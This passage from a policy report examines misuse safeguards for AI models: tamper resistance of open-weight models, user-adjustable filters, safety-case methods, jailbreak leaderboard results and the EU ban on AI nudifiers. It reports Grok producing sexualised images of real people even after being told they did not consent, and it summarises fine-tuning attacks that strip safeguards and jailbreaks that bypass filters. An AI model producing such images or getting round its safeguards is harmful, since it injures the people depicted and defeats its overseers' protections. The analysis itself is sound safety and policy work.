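Compared with the version without them, the safeguard's cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

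The test doesn't show how much more training it would take to restore the lost ability. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 training steps is a poor guide, because their models had learned almost nothing about the forbidden subject, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro still solves four in five hacking tasks.

### Training a model to resist modification

Other methods leave the knowledge in the model but try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Their developers often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Some fail much sooner, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods.

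*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. It rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Every model, including the five with defences, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

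Without the limit on lost ability, some models scored high on harmfulness after the attack had damaged them so badly that their answers might not have helped anyone. The 0.74 figure leaves out most of these cases, so it better indicates the real danger.

Wallace and colleagues tried something similar on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without any loss of general ability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release. Without such a test, a low attack success rate describes only the version the developer uploaded. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between an intact model and one stripped of its safeguards grows with the model's size, so tests of the intact version may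 become more misleading as models get larger.

### Staged release and licences

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few people first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai, the Chinese company that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access through the company's service, and Z.ai published the weights last. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, the framework's other co-author, said they knew of no Chinese company that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

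The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's protections 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but UK and US government testers had found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive hacking.

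The main benefit of a staged release is time. It doesn't make the weights more resistant to further training. Fasano and colleagues report that when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking skills, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open-weight developer could give defenders a similar head start, but only until the day it releases the weights. The developer can also use the early stages to discover a problem and cancel the release, which is impossible once the weights are public.

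Licence terms don't change the model either. A developer can forbid harmful uses, but someone planning a crime has much less reason to comply than a company with a reputation and a legal department. Tse and colleagues warn that when people modify a model and upload it again, the original restrictions don't reliably carry over. A later user may then break a rule without having seen it. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods for tracing a modified model back to its original could help developers enforce their licences.

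### Do removable safeguards deserve any credit?

Sceptics argue that a filter on an open-weight model should not count as a safeguard against misuse, because the people it is supposed to stop will delete it. Casper and colleagues leave output filters out of their list of technical safeguards for this reason. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public, and that further training may undo even that.

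Both groups still want developers to supply filters. Casper and colleagues think releasing filters with a model can be very valuable. Tse and colleagues argue that filters help prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for their own protections. For example, if a school builds a homework assistant on an open-weight model and keeps the filter, its pupils can't switch the filter off, so it protects them as well as it would on a hosted service.

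The sceptics are right about anyone who runs the model to cause harm, but not about these pupils. The developer can't promise that schools will keep the filter, and lexica.art shows that an operator may not. It also can't easily find out how many do, because it can't see what happens to downloaded copies. The school can much more easily show whether it has kept the filter, because it can check its own settings and test its own product.

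Operators can also weaken a model's protection by accident. Tse and colleagues note that training a model on ordinary data can make it refuse less often. If the school trained the assistant on its own worksheets, the model's refusals might weaken, but the separate filter would stay the same. That is a good reason to supply a filter even with a model that already refuses well.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

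Some developers argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, rather than by the harm it could do without its safeguards. If people can already get equally dangerous help elsewhere, they say, publishing another model adds little risk, even if its safeguards are easy to remove.

OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but the researchers hadn't given those models the same training, so they probably overestimated this difference.

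How much Kimi K3 adds for an attacker depends heavily on which other models the attacker can use. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore adds a lot for an attacker limited to open-weight models, and apparently nothing for one who can use the best closed models.

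But the testers had disabled some of the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by defeating the safeguards. These comparisons are fair only if attackers can defeat the safeguards on closed models. Rathi and Radford believe attackers can, with jailbreaks that are easy to find. But Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If safeguards on closed models stop even some attackers, a comparison that ignores them understates how much an open-weight release adds to what attackers can do.

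Moonshot's cuts also look better when judged by marginal risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored almost five points below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on the hacking test, but would have scored almost five points above it without the cuts. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and it achieved this in comparison with DeepSeek's model.

The argument becomes weaker when every developer uses it, because each new model becomes part of the next one's comparison. If ten releases in a row each added 5 percent to what was freely available, the total would rise by 63 percent, although each release looked minor. Open-weight models have also been catching up. The UK institute put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tse and colleagues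 therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly as well as the latest release. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, so that earlier releases can't keep raising the baseline.

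## When can a safety case give credit to a user-held setting?

A safety case can give a user-held setting credit for the harm it still prevents after users have adjusted it as they like. For a malicious customer, that is the protection left at the worst permitted setting. For customers who don't want harmful output, it is the protection at the settings they use. Engineers in computer security and the chemical industry worked out the principles behind these rules decades ago.

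### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly relied on a barrier around each machine and cleared everyone inside to see everything on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a shared machine faces a different threat, a malicious user with a legitimate account. Commercial computers couldn't withstand such a user because their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental. Like the controls on those computers, a filter that any customer can switch off can contain errors but not attacks.

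Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what each user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The Honeywell 635, a large computer of the time, did not meet these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. Any checking was then left to the operating system, which together with its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

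A filter that customers can switch off isn't always invoked, but one with a limited range of settings can be if the service runs it on every request. Anderson also held that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. By the same reasoning, when an AI company lets an approved customer turn off a filter, the customer's own moderation becomes part of the safeguard, and the safety case needs evidence about that moderation.

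The ban on tampering has to cover the setting as well as the filter. A filter that no one can alter may still give little protection if a teenager can loosen its setting from a parent's open session. Anderson's design left this problem to other measures because it assumed that the system had already identified each user correctly.

Most AI filters can't meet the third requirement. They are usually neural networks, and nobody can test every picture or sentence they might receive. But the code that rejects forbidden settings and sends each request to the filter can be a few lines long. A developer can therefore be nearly certain that the filter runs, but will have only statistical evidence of what it catches. A safety case should make these two claims separately.

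### Where the software enforces the limit

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that relies on the user's software to protect it. In one example, the user's program asks for a password and sends a change of address only if the password is correct. The server doesn't repeat the check, so an attacker who alters the program can skip it and change someone else's address.

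Suppose a children's drawing app offers safety tolerances from 0 to 2 and sends the chosen number to an image service that accepts 0 to 5. Someone who alters the app can send a 5, so the worst permitted setting is 5, not 2. To enforce the limit of 2, the operator has to check the number on a server the user doesn't control.

MITRE still sees some value in checks on the user's device, because they give honest users quick feedback and can help detect attacks. If the unaltered drawing app can't send a 4, a request with a 4 is a sign that somebody has modified the app.

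Leaving authentication to the user's software is a common mistake, even in products that lives may depend on. MITRE cites a 2022 study of ten manufacturers' industrial control products, many of which are used in electricity and water supply. The researchers reported 56 vulnerabilities and found that several manufacturers had made this mistake.

### What counts as a layer of protection

Chemical companies use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that figure by the chance that each safeguard fails. According to *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent, and auditable. An effective safeguard prevents the consequence when it works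 as designed. It must also be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers, and someone must be able to check it.

Suppose a broken level sensor causes a tank to overfill once every ten years. An alarm fails one time in ten, and a relief system fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the tank spills about once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same broken sensor, it won't sound, so it gets no credit and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

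A malicious customer with a filter slider is like the broken sensor, because the same person both starts the accident and disables the protection. The slider is more independent when the model produces a violent image the customer never wanted, since the model's mistake doesn't change the slider's setting. Primatech, an industrial safety consultancy, notes that a safeguard may qualify as an independent layer for one hazard but not another, and that people often misjudge which safeguards qualify.

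### Tests for a user-held setting

Together, these principles suggest six questions that a safety case should answer before it gives a setting credit:

1. Which user and which harm does the claim cover?
2. If that user is malicious, how much protection remains at the worst permitted combination of settings?
3. If the user isn't malicious, how much protection does the control provide at the settings such users choose?
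4. Can one action or one fault disable this control and another safeguard together?
5. Does the provider log changes to the setting?
6. Which updates would make the evidence out of date?

The claim "The filter reduces harm" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the user, the harm and the setting, as in "The filter prevents most unwanted violent images for customers who leave it at 2." This wording also makes clear that the evidence doesn't cover a customer who wants to make intimate images of a real person.

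The worst permitted setting may be partway along the range, as the steering experiments showed, or it may be a combination of settings. AIChE notes that analysts often refuse to consider two simultaneous failures, which they call "double jeopardy", even though they sometimes need to. Unrelated machines rarely break at the same moment, but one person can loosen two settings in a few seconds. The developer should therefore let its red team, a group that attacks the system to find weaknesses, use every setting available to customers and change settings between requests.

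The developer also has to avoid concluding that a setting is less safe because of a chance result. Suppose the true attack success rate is 10 percent at each of 20 settings, and testers try 100 requests at each. The highest of the 20 measured rates will typically be about 16 percent by chance. Testers can use a first round to find the settings with the highest measured rates, then test those settings again with new requests.

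For ordinary users, the developer needs a random sample of real requests, with the setting in use for each one. Running the same test prompts at every setting isn't enough, because people who loosen a filter may make different requests from those who don't. The developer should also measure how often the control blocks harmless requests.

A single user setting can weaken or disable several safeguards at once. If a "professional mode" loosens a filter and also turns off abuse monitoring, the safety case can't count the filter and the monitoring as independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that developers test safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, while combined tests can reveal problems that appear only when the safeguards interact.

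A log should record who changed the setting, when, and the old and new values. It doesn't need to contain anyone's conversations. Without such a log, the developer can't show which settings ordinary users choose, and an investigator can't tell whether a harmful image was generated under the default setting.

Logs can also reveal a setting that somebody loosened and forgot. Analysts using LOPA can sometimes count only the periods when a hazard is present, but AIChE warns that this requires a reliable way to find hidden faults before each period begins. Similarly, a school that claims credit for a strict filter during lessons would need to check the filter before each lesson or use software that resets it automatically.

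The developer has to test again after an update to the model, the filter or the permitted range, even if the numbers on the slider are the same. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards for each major configuration of a model rather than once per model, and adding oversight when a developer relaxes restrictions for vetted researchers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues go further and want auditors to monitor whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it.

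### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. Without a filter, 2 percent of ordinary requests and 60 percent of malicious ones lead to harm. At the filter's default setting, the rates fall to 0.5 and 20 percent.

Once the service adds the filter, all customers might leave it at the default. If they can switch it off, those who send 10 percent of the ordinary requests and all of the malicious requests might do so. If they can only loosen it, the same customers might choose the loosest permitted setting, where the harm rate is 1 percent for ordinary requests and 35 percent for malicious ones.

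| Situation | Harms from ordinary requests | Harms from malicious requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 19,800 | 6,000 | 25,800 |
| Everyone keeps the default | 4,950 | 2,000 | 6,950 |
| Some ordinary users and all malicious users switch it off | 6,435 | 6,000 | 12,435 |
| The same users choose the loosest permitted setting | 5,445 | 3,500 | 8,945 |

Testing the filter only at its default setting would suggest that it prevents 73 percent of all harm. If customers can switch it off, it prevents 52 percent, but even that figure is misleading because the filter prevents about two thirds of the harm from ordinary requests and none from malicious ones. If customers can adjust it only within the limited range, it prevents about 73 percent of the harm from ordinary requests and 42 percent of the harm from malicious ones, and the safety case can credit it with both reductions.

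The total counts every harm equally. But a malicious harm might be 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, for example if the ordinary harm is an upsetting picture and the malicious harm is a fake intimate image of a real person. With that weighting, a filter with an off switch reduces the weighted harm by only 2 percent, compared with 43 percent for the limited range.

The example also assumes that ordinary users who switch off the filter make the same kinds of requests as everyone else. Suppose instead that 8 percent of the requests from users who switch it off would lead to harm without a filter, while the average for all ordinary requests stays at 2 percent. If the filter still stops three quarters of the harm from everyone who keeps it on, 10,890 ordinary harms remain instead of 6,435. The filter then prevents 45 percent of ordinary harm rather than two thirds, although the same share of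 requests bypasses it.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary company's AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company trains it to refuse requests for such help, filters requests and answers, checks customers' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and fixes the weaknesses every day. The company must show that the assistant adds no more than an agreed amount of expected harm.

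The work starts with a measurement of how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Each member of a red team tries to obtain useful answers. The company records how many requests succeed and how much time the person has spent evading the safeguards.
3. The main test doesn't ban anyone, because constant bans would leave the team little time to look for weaknesses. The company instead adds time to a tester's score for each ban that person would have received. A second team measures how hard it is to get around a ban and the identity checks.
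4. The company combines the results into a curve that estimates the time a novice would need to get any given number of requests past the safeguards.

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant increases the risk. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would cause. The risk is:

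risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average takes into account how long different people persist. Safeguards lower it by making each person spend longer to reach the same chance of success:

chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) = chance without safeguards after r/Q

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes to the unprotected assistant per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

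Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 novices try each year and each needs 200 answers. Each has a 10 percent chance of success with all 200 answers and no chance with fewer. At ten requests a day, the assistant without safeguards supplies the answers in 20 days. If 40 novices would persist that long, an average of four succeed each year. If safeguards add 60 days and only five novices would persist for 80 days, the average falls to 0.5.

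The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant seems to contain a mistake. It uses the chance of success with the unprotected assistant instead of the separate chance the paper defines for people with no assistant. A developer who copied the formula would subtract too much and could conclude that releasing the assistant reduces risk.

The company keeps testing after release because users may discover and share new jailbreaks. It promises to fix the problem within one month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly stopped working against a jailbreak that anyone could use, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so one month was fast enough in that case. The UK's AI Security Institute helped write the safety case. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as one possible path and stresses that developers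 have to keep revisiting its assumptions.

### Where a setting would enter the safety case

A user-held setting affects several claims in this safety case, including the claim that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product. Clymer and colleagues justify even a small difference between the test and the release in how often the company repairs weaknesses. If the red team tested a filter at setting 2 and customers can choose 5, that difference also needs a justification.

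In the invented example, suppose the safeguards add 60 days at the default setting but only ten at the loosest. A novice would then need 30 days at the loosest setting. If 25 of the 100 novices would persist that long, 2.5 would succeed each year, five times the estimate at the default. The calculation for malicious users should therefore use the curve the red team produces when it can choose its own settings.

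The safety case also requires the red team to have at least the resources a novice has, including information about the system. Those resources should include access to settings, because a red team that can only type messages wouldn't represent API customers who can also write a system prompt, lower the reasoning effort and loosen a filter.

Finally, the safety case claims that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That isn't true of a filter that customers can turn off. The company could restrict the claim to safeguards that customers can't remove, and give the filter credit only for reducing harm to ordinary users.

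The company couldn't use the month allowed for corrections to excuse a careless change to the permitted range. It may not foresee a new jailbreak, but it decides when to add a looser setting and can test it first. If users later discover a dangerous combination of permitted settings, the company could quickly block that combination on its servers.

This kind of safety case suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to use when a few requests can cause significant harm. Making a fake intimate image may take only one request, and the image may already be circulating by the time the company notices and fixes the weakness. The protection at the worst permitted setting therefore has to be strong from the start.

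### FAR.AI's tests in July 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of leading models. The researchers combined publicly known techniques into attacks, choosing the combinations at random for 1,000 attacks and with an expert's guidance for 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in any one area.

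The researchers also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's summary, gives the lower limit on that cost for the two models that withstood every attack.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
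|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand known or easily found attacks of these kinds, using defences that other developers have already publicly described and deployed. Existing methods could therefore make a failing model more secure, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable because the standard leaves out some attacks, including those that adapt to a model's responses.

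Attacks that the testers didn't try could also work, even if every attack they tried failed. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3 percent of all combinations could still work, at 95 percent confidence. There were more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could work. Anderson similarly argued that when a team in his day tried and failed to break into a computer system, the system's security remained unknown.

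Timm and colleagues tested the models mostly at high reasoning levels, which generally make them harder to jailbreak. They call this a conservative choice, which is right for the claim that Grok and Gemini are vulnerable, since both failed near their most robust setting. But testing at high reasoning can make a model look safer than it is at lower levels, so the choice is not conservative for a claim that a model is safe. This is less of a problem for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers first screened at medium reasoning.

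The results for two versions of Grok show why each update needs new tests for each harm. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced a similar or higher number on Grok 4.5. The update could therefore have strengthened a safety case for biological misuse while weakening one for hacking.

FAR.AI recommends independent filters for both requests and answers. These filters can catch known attacks and clearly harmful content that the model fails to refuse, and they should take the earlier conversation into account. But disguised or indirect wording can often get past a text filter, so FAR.AI advises developers to use filters as one layer among several. It also recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations.

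A second layer helps most when someone has already got past the first. If that person can switch off the filter, it provides no backup, however well it works at its default setting. Timm and colleagues also advise developers to train models so that a user's instructions can't disable safety behaviour. An off switch for the filter would give users another way to remove protection, without having to get around that training.

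### Does worst-case testing ignore ordinary users?

One can object that worst-case testing alone ignores the protection a good default gives ordinary users. In the invented example with the off switch, that protection prevents 13,365 harms.

AIChE recognises a similar problem in chemical plants. The simplest way to assess a leak of flammable gas is to assume the gas will always ignite. This assumption can greatly overstate the risk, and it hides the difference between a leak beside a flame and one in an empty field. Clymer and colleagues likewise warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

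The objection is a good reason to measure the benefit to ordinary users, but not to average it with the risk from malicious ones. A safety case can report the two results separately and compare each with a suitable limit. The result for ordinary users might be compared with a limit on upsetting images per million requests, and the result for malicious users with a limit on intimate images of real people. AIChE also requires the limit to match the method. A limit designed for average behaviour may be too strict for a worst-case estimate, and one designed for worst-case estimates may be too lenient for an average.

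A stronger version of the objection is that some malicious users are lazy or don't know about the setting. If half of the malicious requests in the example came from people who left the filter at its default, malicious harms would fall from 6,000 to 4,000. A developer could try to prove this benefit by checking which settings banned customers had used. But the ban records would miss people who were never caught, and the benefit could disappear as soon as someone published advice about the setting. A safety case might give the setting some temporary credit if the potential harm is of limited severity, but not if it is a biological weapon.

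Separate results also help a developer decide what to improve. With the off switch still available, halving the harm rate for ordinary requests at the default would prevent about 2,200 more ordinary harms and no malicious ones. Replacing the off switch with the loosest permitted setting would prevent 990 more ordinary harms and 2,500 malicious ones. A developer that can make only one change should improve the default if ordinary harms are the more serious problem, or remove the off switch if it is more worried about what malicious customers do to other people.

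## What do the law and regulators expect of protections a user can switch off?

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the European Union that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Many ordinary image generators can make such images, so the law has to distinguish those with adequate protection from those without it.

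### What the ban requires

The ban applies to a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, if it intends the system to make the forbidden material. It also applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

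The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, safe prompt design, filters and abuse detection. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. It must also keep working when users try to get around it in foreseeable ways that need no significant technical modification.

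A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties of its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is consulting on more detailed draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

It is an open question how unlikely "sufficiently" unlikely is. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act's main concepts alongside a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of further measures would far outweigh their benefit. On that reading, letting users turn off a filter against intimate images would be hard to defend. Black Forest Labs already locks such a filter while leaving its gore filter adjustable, so a competitor would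 struggle to argue that locking it is impracticable.

### Could a removable filter be enough?

The regulation doesn't mention sliders or default settings, but its wording suggests that a filter any customer can switch off can't satisfy the law by itself. Moving a slider isn't a technical modification, and a provider that offers a looser setting can foresee that somebody will choose it. The provider would therefore need other protections that are adequate at the least protective setting it permits.

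A system prompt could count, since the preamble lists safe prompt design, but only if users can't replace it and tests show that it withstands foreseeable attempts to make the model ignore it. A negative prompt that the user can clear would fail for the same reason as a removable filter.

A filter that users can't switch off may still be inadequate. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of a person, but people can get around these blocks. The law doesn't require a filter to be perfect, but a provider must respond once it learns of a working bypass.

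Open-weight models are harder to judge. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but want lawmakers to design its scope and liability carefully. According to Köver, the group worries that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle research and favour the largest companies. She writes that the new rules address this by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its protections, responsible for the result as a new system.

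That leaves a gap for optional filters such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker. If skipping a separate filter isn't a *significant* modification, the original developer could still be responsible for what the unfiltered system produces. If it is, a developer could comply by attaching a filter that it knows many people will remove. The preamble says only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider releases the system, for example as open source. Treating the skipping of a filter as a significant modification would reward the protection that is least effective against malicious users, so the final guidelines need to settle the question.

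### Consent checkboxes

The preamble calls for systems meant to make intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that "nudifier" websites, which claim to remove the clothes from people in photos, mainly ask the user to confirm that they have this consent. But the user has a reason to lie, and the person in the photo may never find out.

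Nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The investigation tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

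The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the person in the picture didn't exist. But a site that reliably checked consent should have asked for some evidence before going ahead. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how these sites process photos or a legal way to test the sites with real photos that people have donated.

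The ban also applies to a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, if they use it to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's general definition of a deployer, however, excludes people using AI for private, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home may be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act restricts him only through the duties it places on the provider. This makes it more important that the provider doesn't let him switch off the protections.

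### Who enforces the ban

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. The Commission also has authority over AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

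A national authority would usually oversee a nudifier built on another company's model. At least two of the sites in Mantzarlis's investigation sent photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight model family.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. That might not deter a profitable site, so blocking access or cutting off its suppliers may matter more. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google.

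### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals more directly with protections that someone can switch off. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to use safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or hostile retraining, given how they release the model. When they assess a mitigation, they have to consider whether people could circumvent, deactivate or subvert it. A company could still offer an adjustable filter, but it couldn't assess the risk as though everyone kept the default. xAI signed the chapter and lists system prompts among its safeguards, so where its customers can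 replace or counteract those prompts, it can't assess the risk as though they all left them in place.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Enforcement began a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only the Commission can enforce the duties for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

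### Grok's image editing

Grok was a major reason for the nudification ban. In late December 2025, xAI added picture editing to Grok on the social network X. Users could ask Grok to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. A separate image and video tool, Grok Imagine, had offered a "spicy" mode since the previous summer. Users could thus choose to generate sexual content, but the people in the photos had no setting that reliably prevented it.

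Eunews reports an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 depictions of child sexual abuse. "Sexualised" would be more accurate than "explicit", because the group also counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The totals are approximate because the group extrapolated them from a sample.

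xAI's owner, Elon Musk, at first put the responsibility on users. He wrote in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Payment may make users easier to identify, but it doesn't prevent a single image, and the British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

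In mid-January X announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. These restrictions were a locked minimum only if they covered every route to the same model. When Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks later with photos of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised versions in most cases, even after they had told it that the person didn't consent.

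Regulators mostly treated the images as the company's responsibility as well as the users'. iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* reports that EU investigations of X began almost immediately under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and under data protection law. The UK regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January. In a joint statement described in Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, 61 data protection authorities reminded organisations that develop and use such tools of their legal duties, and singled out image generation built into social media.

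In March, the European Parliament's committees backed a ban by 101 votes to 9. The final version applies only to intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it doesn't cover everything that people did with Grok. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore falls outside the ban if it doesn't expose those parts, although other laws may apply. X's own rule from January would be stricter on this point if X fully enforced it.

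### Removable guards and optional alarms

Courts have dealt with removable protections on machines for decades. Under product-liability law, a person injured by a product defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer. A design can be defective because it ignores how people are likely to misuse the product. EU machinery law accordingly requires guards that are not easy to bypass or disable.

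In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court considered a plastic-moulding machine that stopped when its safety gate was open. An employer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and was crushed. Although the manufacturer had reason to expect the alteration, the court ruled in its favour. It reasoned that a manufacturer must sell a reasonably safe product but need not make its safety features impossible to circumvent.

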